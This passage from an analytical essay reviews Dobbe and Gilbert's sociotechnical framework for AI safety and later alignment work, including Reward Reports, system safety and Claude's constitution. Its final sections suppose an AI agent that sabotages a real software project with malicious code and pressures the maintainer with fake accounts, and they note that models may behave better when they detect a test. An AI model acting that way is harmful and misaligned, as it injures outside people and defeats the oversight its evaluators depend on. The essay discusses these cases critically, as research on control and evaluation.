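Dobbe and colleagues swap the slogans for verification and validation. The error appears in the 2019 paper, the 2021 preprint and the journal version. In 2021 they added a correct opening question to each definition. For verification, they ask whether the system meets its specifications, and for validation, how it performs in its empirical context. But they kept the reversed slogans in brackets beside these questions. The mistake doesn't damage the argument, although it is awkward in a framework for engineers.

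A team should do both kinds of test, so the dilemma is how to divide limited time and money between them. Too much laboratory work can leave a system unprepared for the world. Dobbe and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers rely heavily on simulation and may fit the software to features that real roads don't have. They thought that Amazon had verified Rekognition's confidence levels extensively in-house, and that the ACLU's test exposed a weakness in validation.

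Even a well-tested system leaves a choice that testing cannot make. Suppose a police force runs searches in which there are 100 true matches to find. With a loose threshold the software finds 95 of them and also returns 200 false matches. With a strict one it finds 70 and returns 5 false matches. Give each true match a value of 1, and let c be the harm done by a false match on the same scale:

- The loose threshold scores 95 − 200c.
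- The strict threshold scores 70 − 5c.
- The loose threshold wins if 95 − 200c is greater than 70 − 5c, which means that c must be less than 25/195, or about 0.13.

So the loose threshold is better only if a false match does less than about an eighth as much harm as a true match does good. If c is 0.1, the loose threshold scores 75 against 69.5. If c is 0.2, it scores 55 against 69.

Once somebody supplies c, a computer can search every possible threshold for the best one, but it can't work out c from the photographs. Researchers could count how many false matches led to an arrest and how long people spent in custody, which would help, but someone would still have to weigh a night in a cell against a solved burglary. The harms and benefits also fall on different people, and a single value of c adds them together as if they fell on one person.

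Amazon gave its customers a slider for the threshold and advice on where to set it for different purposes. If the figures above were real, an officer who moved the slider to the loose setting would be treating c as less than 0.13, probably without thinking about it. Dobbe and colleagues doubted that such a setting could show agreement among everyone with a stake in the system, and noted that some of Amazon's thresholds looked arbitrary.

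In 2019 they wanted engineers to reach a consensus on how to divide their testing effort. By 2021 they were asking for stewardship, which means putting that effort where stakeholders feel the risk most urgently rather than pursuing accuracy in the abstract. This is an improvement, because a team of engineers could easily agree on a bad value of c.

### Integration: exit or voice

The last dilemma comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. When a company or other organisation lets people down, they can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Dobbe and colleagues turn these options into questions for whoever runs an AI system. The questions about exit are whether people can withdraw from the system completely, whether withdrawing is risky for them, whether there is an alternative, and what happens to their data afterwards. The questions about voice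 are whether people who stay have a clear way to make proposals and whether anybody tests those proposals.

Exit suits customers, who can shop elsewhere, and voice suits citizens, who have rights. In 2019 Dobbe and colleagues linked this distinction to two ways of regulating Rekognition. If the agreements behind it are private contracts, a private body could certify which features and uses of data the product rules out. If they are public assurances, a public body should accredit the system and guarantee that people's legal protections come first in every use. At the time, they said administrators should be explicit about whether they were treating people as consumers or as citizens. By 2021 they wanted administrators to treat people as both, because social media had shown that the roles overlap and that leaving is often unrealistic.

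Their two examples show how hard it is to preserve exit and voice in facial recognition. They suggest that a provider could preserve exit by letting vulnerable groups opt out of a publicly run system. But a street camera has to capture a face before the software can tell whether that person has opted out. They also suggest that the provider could preserve voice by giving its contractors a standard agreement to pass on to anyone whose data the system will use. The agreement would tell people what was happening, but it wouldn't by itself give them a way to object.

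Later work on Hirschman also suggests that having some of each may not be enough. *Taking Voice Seriously* predicts that leaders will respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy or impossible, but are less likely to when it is possible but hard. An opt-out that required a form, a fee and a visit to a police station would be an example of the hard case. The theory is about leaders and their members, though, and a passer-by whose face appears in a police search is not Amazon's customer and may not vote in that city. For such a person, the public accountability the authors ask for here probably has to come from a court or a regulator.

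### What the framework lacks in practice

Dobbe and colleagues call their framework a "conceptual depiction" and report no trial of it. The 2021 version also leaves out the Rekognition case, so it has no worked example of the four practices and no evidence that using the framework changes what a team builds. Such an effect would not be easy to test, because the authors describe their dilemmas as "forms of situational alertness" rather than a checklist, and an outsider can't readily check whether a team has been alert.

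The four dilemmas, which the authors present as hard choices, are also less alike than they suggest. Leaving a feature out and modelling it wrongly are two ways to fail, and no one would want either. Verification and validation compete for a budget. A good system should offer both exit and voice. Only inclusion and resolution look much like goods that a team must trade against each other.

A bigger gap is that the framework has no rule for ending a disagreement. The authors hope for a "legitimate consensus" and ask the participants to agree on a decision-making process, but they don't say what it should be. Political philosophers have long worried about this problem. *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* argues that public discussion is less likely to produce a consensus as the citizenry gets larger, and that if people still disagree, they need some way to combine their views, such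 as a majority vote.

The choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose a panel of three agrees that police may use Rekognition only if the software is accurate enough and the oversight is adequate:

| Panel member | Accurate enough? | Adequate oversight? | Allow police use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Resident | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

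The police get the software if the panel votes on the two conditions, because both pass, but not if it votes directly on police use. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. All three members have been consistent and have listened to one another, so more discussion may not help, and somebody has to choose the voting rule beforehand.

The authors accept that developers are subject to other people's power, that a few companies control much of AI research and infrastructure, and that selling software as ready-made online services has made it harder to design values into a product. Amazon's Rekognition is such a service. An Amazon engineer who wanted to practise solidarity would not meet most of the people whose faces customers search for, and could not make a police department consult them. The authors also mention concerns that organisations increasingly co-opt participatory design and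 strip it of its substance. For example, a company could hold workshops with residents and then ship the product it had already planned.

In a June 2021 preprint, Dobbe and colleagues called for democratic structures that could impose oversight and dissent "that have the teeth" to deal with new hazards. In the journal version, they call instead for oversight and dissent that respond to hazards "through citizen deliberation", and they don't explain the change. The earlier wording was better, because the framework already has plenty of deliberation and very little that could force a company to act on it.

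### Deliberation as the goal of safety

Dobbe and colleagues answer some of this by arguing that AI safety should aim at deliberation itself, instead of treating it only as a means to a safe system. They think deliberation has to continue after a system is built, because the system changes the lives of the people who agreed to it and may change what they want. On the more usual view, deliberation can stop once people have agreed on what "safe" means and engineers have built a system that meets the definition. Dobbe and colleagues quote Rittel and Webber, who wrote in a classic paper on planning that social problems are never solved, "only re-solved". Roughly, on their view, a system stays safe only as long as the people it affects can reopen its specification.

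If that is right, the framework can't be faulted for never reaching a final settlement. The winners of a vote also have a reason to keep listening to the losers, who may turn out to be right about what the system does.

But people need decisions in the meantime. While residents, police and engineers discuss the right threshold for Rekognition, the software keeps running at the one its owner or customer chose, unless someone can suspend it. A long deliberation can suit whoever already controls the system. A community could also deliberate well and still approve software that sends innocent people to jail. The authors would presumably want those people in the discussion, but nobody knows in advance whom the software will misidentify.

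Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom the paper quotes with approval, describes the goal of safety control as enforcing constraints on a system's behavior. Deliberation can help people choose those constraints. They might decide that police may never arrest anyone based only on a match, but someone with authority over the police would still have to enforce that rule.

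## 2021 to 2026: the relation to alignment research and the authors' later work

Gilbert's dissertation contains two quite different accounts of alignment research, one in the joint paper and the other in his own introduction. In the introduction, he writes admiringly for several pages about CIRL, the game in which a robot helps a person while learning what that person wants.

### One driver and a public road

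Gilbert wants to know what people would have to become before a machine could learn their values completely. He isn't much concerned with whether anyone could play the game in real life. A person who teaches a robot to make coffee has to break a habit into steps, decide which steps matter and notice when the robot has learned the wrong thing. If the lesson fails, the designer can divide the task differently and try again. Gilbert considers this already a kind of deliberation, which the designer can join without first settling what the person values.

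His main example is a man who teaches his own self-driving car how he likes it to cruise on a highway, cross a four-way stop, merge into traffic and pass cyclists. If the lessons go well and everybody stays safe, the car has learned what its owner wants from a drive, but it has learned nothing from the cyclists or the city. Roads belong to everyone, which is why taxpayers pay to repair roads they never use. Houston might want fewer vehicles downtown, or Chicago might want self-driving services to connect its wealthy suburbs with the South Side. The car could not learn either goal from its owner, however many lessons he gave.

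Gilbert considers a version of the game in which a company's planners teach a whole fleet of cars and public bodies certify the results. This would make the cars easier to oversee. But the fleet would still be learning to use roads efficiently, and someone else would have to decide what purpose the roads should serve.

Part of his argument goes beyond what the mathematics supports. He thinks the game would require a vast new network of sensors and communications, because otherwise cars could not observe drivers' behaviour even partially. In the game, both players see every action, and only θ, which represents what the human wants, is hidden from the robot. A car could learn a good deal from its owner's steering and braking on an ordinary road. His better point, which this correction does not affect, is that the basic game has one human with one θ, and no single person's θ can determine the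 purpose of a public road.

The joint paper is harsher than Gilbert's own reading. Dobbe and colleagues write that value alignment assumes a "deterministic description" of people's preferences, which either exists already or is there for machines to discover. That is true of the basic CIRL game, where chance fixes θ before the first move, but it is less fair to the field. As *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, a designer who lets a machine learn an uncertain target from behaviour does not have to fix the target in advance, although behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people value. The same paper separates deciding what the target should be from finding out what people want, which is close to Dobbe and Gilbert's distinction between indeterminacy and uncertainty. Gilbert's own reading is fairer because he saw that a designer can learn from the game without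 believing that a complete description of anyone's values exists.

### Incomplete contracts

Some of CHAI's own researchers had also looked beyond individual preferences. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the CIRL paper, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, compared a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists have known for decades that contracts leave things out, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and a court may be unable to check whether someone kept a promise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

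In their example, which they borrowed from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day a vase stands in its path. Here is a version with invented numbers. The direct route allows 20 boxes an hour and the detour allows 18, so a robot that earns one point per box goes straight through the vase. A human worker on the same pay would consider what other people will think:

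- She puts the chance of blame for breaking the vase at 90%, and blame would cost her as much as 10 boxes' pay. The direct route is worth 20 − 0.9 × 10 = 11, so she takes the detour.
- If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, she puts the chance of blame at 10%. The direct route is now worth 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 19, and she breaks the vase.

Her written contract is the same in both cases. The missing term comes from courts, customs and the opinions of the people around her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need a similar ability to predict what a community will condemn. They called this a separate research programme from learning preferences, because a group's norms emerge from its members' interactions and can't be reduced to what each member wants.

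This is close to what Dobbe and Gilbert were saying, but Dobbe and colleagues cite the paper where it doesn't belong, in their discussion of epistemicism, next to the hope that some mathematical function describes what people care about.

The two positions still differ. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a robot to read the norms of its community, which works for vases because people have long-established norms about breaking them. But people in a city that has never had a fleet of self-driving cars have no settled view about whether the fleet should discourage trips downtown. Once the cars arrive, people will also change how they travel and, as a result, what they consider acceptable.

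### What a Reward Report records

Gilbert then offered designers practical help in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which summarised a paper he had written with four colleagues. They sort the effects of self-driving fleets into technical problems, which engineers only have to solve; sociotechnical problems, where someone still has to justify giving designers control of the matter; and social problems, which have no clear definition because people have not reached a consensus. Engineers can measure and work on a fleet's direct effect on air quality now, but mining cobalt for the batteries raises political and legal questions about supply chains. The sorting is useful, but a company that does it has an obvious reason to label an awkward problem "social" and leave it alone. Gilbert thinks that fleets will probably have to become public utilities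 or answer to public officials.

He also worked on a new kind of documentation. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, proposed it to policymakers, and thanked both Dobbe and CHAI for their help. In the same year Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, set out a full template. Existing documents mostly describe a dataset or a model at one moment. A Reward Report describes what a system is optimising, and its developers keep revising it as they see what the system does in the world. It has six sections:

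| Section | What the developers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system, and when the current reward applies |
| Optimization intent | The goal, what the reward measures, what it leaves out, and known ways to game it |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests are at stake, and how people can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How the team built the reward, and which effects lie outside the model |
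| Evaluation | Which tests the team ran, and how far they predict behaviour in use |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, what triggers an early revision, and a log of changes |

The main novelty of a Reward Report is its log of changes. When Amazon changed its advice to police about Rekognition's threshold, the public learned of it from a spokesperson and a blog post. In a Reward Report, Amazon would have had to record each change, its date and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues also suggest that a report could name a group of stakeholders with the power to demand an audit, which comes closer to enforceable dissent than anything in the four practices.

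They tried the template on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. Working with its designers, they raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take it offline, and which stakeholders could veto its public operation. These are the right questions, but a report can only record a veto that a stakeholder already has. The examples illustrate the template but do not test whether filling it in changes what a team builds.

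### Dobbe and system safety

Dobbe's later work moved towards enforcement. In slides for an invited talk at an AI safety workshop, Dobbe (2022) still listed vagueness as a central problem, and wrote that safety needs sociotechnical specification because people understand and experience safety differently. He then turned to system safety, the branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson. In his handbook chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he adopted her lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

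In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) gives two examples of how reliability differs from safety. A very accurate facial recognition system will reliably help a user who wants to persecute a minority. A weather model used in aviation can be wrong without endangering a flight, because crews receive live measurements and have trained for sudden changes.

The method works from the top down. Engineers start with a harm they want to prevent, look for conditions anywhere in the system that could lead to it, and impose constraints on the people and components involved. For a police force that uses Rekognition, the harm might be a wrongful arrest, and one hazardous condition is an officer who treats a match as proof. One constraint would be a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone. Better software would produce fewer wrong matches, but no one could learn from its accuracy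 whether officers were following the rule.

The 2025 text was a response to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. Dobbe objected that its glossary defined a system as AI models plus components such as interfaces and content filters, which left out people. He also argued that training a model on human feedback may make it more reliable but cannot by itself justify calling it safe. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Adam Dahlgren Lindström, Dobbe and colleagues developed that criticism and argued that the three goals in the title are in tension with each other.

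He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Safety depends on context, and a general-purpose model has no particular context. He recommended simpler, more specialised models for safety-critical work. That is sensible advice for a hospital choosing software, but "oxymoron" goes too far, because some properties of a model matter almost wherever it is used. For example, if one chatbot readily explains how to make a poison and another refuses, it is useful to know this before deciding where to install them.

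Dobbe's other work includes more fieldwork than the joint papers. In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) studied machine learning in the financial industry. They drew on earlier research to list eight dimensions of system vulnerability, including misspecification, the way people interpret a system's output, and accountability. They then checked the list in interviews, eleven of them with people involved in two projects at two banks. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, including Dobbe, interviewed public-sector professionals about the risks they saw and compared the answers with what system safety would predict. The professionals largely did not mention explicit safety goals, structures for enforcing them, or the tendency of systems to drift towards greater risk.

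A third study, *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, examined a model that a major Dutch city had used to help officials detect welfare fraud. The study identified five types of hazard that could have followed the model's introduction, and assessed how far explaining the model's decisions would have helped with each. The three studies suggest that system safety draws attention to problems that practitioners overlook. None compares a team that used the approach with one that didn't, so they can't show that it prevents harm.

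### Alignment with institutions

Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions by different routes. "Sociotechnical alignment" is now its own topic, although *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) criticizes work on it for rarely specifying what socially desirable behaviour is. Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Travis LaCroix are more precise.

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, rejects the idea that people's heads contain ready-made preferences that engineers can extract and build into a model. People learn what is acceptable from others in their group, and she wants AI systems to acquire the same general skill, which she calls normative competence. Her laboratory is testing this with software agents. When a new agent joins an established group, the researchers direct its attention to what the other agents punish, to see whether this helps it work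 out which authority the group follows. Some of the group's norms are "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, so the new agent can't infer them from what would be useful.

Hadfield wants AI to adapt to institutions, whereas Dobbe and Gilbert want people to use institutions to change AI. Her approach also has a weakness that theirs lacks, because an agent that studies which acts people punish may learn that acts are fine if they usually go unnoticed.

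LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. On this account, alignment can fail because the agent has the wrong objective, because the principal can't see or check what the agent is doing, or because the system serves some principals to the detriment of others. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom it is aligned, and what is given up to align it.

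The second kind of failure is a useful addition, because Dobbe and Gilbert said much more about choosing an objective than about checking whether a system pursues it. LaCroix also improves on Dobbe's oxymoron, because he expects alignment to become gradually harder as a system becomes more general, spreads to more settings and affects a more varied group of people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow target and few people have a direct stake in it, while a chatbot for everyone is among the hardest systems to align.

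### Who can contest Claude's constitution?

AI companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which covers much of what Dobbe and Gilbert wanted a sociotechnical specification to include. It explains Claude's purpose and says that Claude serves Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. It also tells Claude to consider others whom its actions affect. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

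Claude's constitution does less well on accountability. Anyone can read and criticise it, but Anthropic decides whether to change it. If Claude harms someone while working for somebody else, that person is entitled to consideration under the constitution but has no vote on its contents. In 2023 Anthropic tried a more inclusive process, in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for an experimental model. In the terms of the 2021 framework, the company has since chosen resolution over inclusion. Hadfield had raised a related objection to training models on written principles. National constitutions use open-ended phrases such as "due process", which mean little until a court with rules about evidence and argument applies them to disputed cases, and Claude's constitution has no such court.

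### A rule that nobody disputed

A technical alignment researcher could accept all of this and still think it misses the hardest problem, because Claude could break its constitution even if a citizens' assembly had approved every line.

Imagine that researchers are testing an AI agent on a computer security task. The agent submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the researchers separately ask the same model whether such an attack would be harmful, it answers that it would.

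No one would need to deliberate about whether this was acceptable, and wider consultation would not help much because the model can already give the right answer. This is also a problem for Hadfield's approach, since a system can be good at predicting what people will condemn and do it anyway. In the vase example, the worker takes the detour because she would be worse off if she were blamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield saw this in 2018, and wrote that a robot must also give negative weight to actions it expects a community to condemn. Making a model do that reliably is a technical problem that deciding on the norms does not solve.

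System safety addresses this by examining the test as well as the model. In this example, the agent can reach the software project only because the researchers left its internet access on. If they turned that access off, the maintainer would be safe whatever the model did. The researchers can impose this constraint, but the maintainer has no say, like the person whose photograph turns up in a police search. Turning off access is also far easier than finding out why the model attacked.

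Isolation suits laboratories, but much of the work that people want from AI agents takes place on the internet, where constraints have to come from monitoring, limited permissions and the model's own restraint. That restraint is hard to test because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Dobbe had highlighted a similar warning in the International AI Safety Report, that assessments miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. He is right that somebody has to control where a model operates and what it can reach. To decide how much freedom to allow, that person also needs to know how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, which only technical research can establish.
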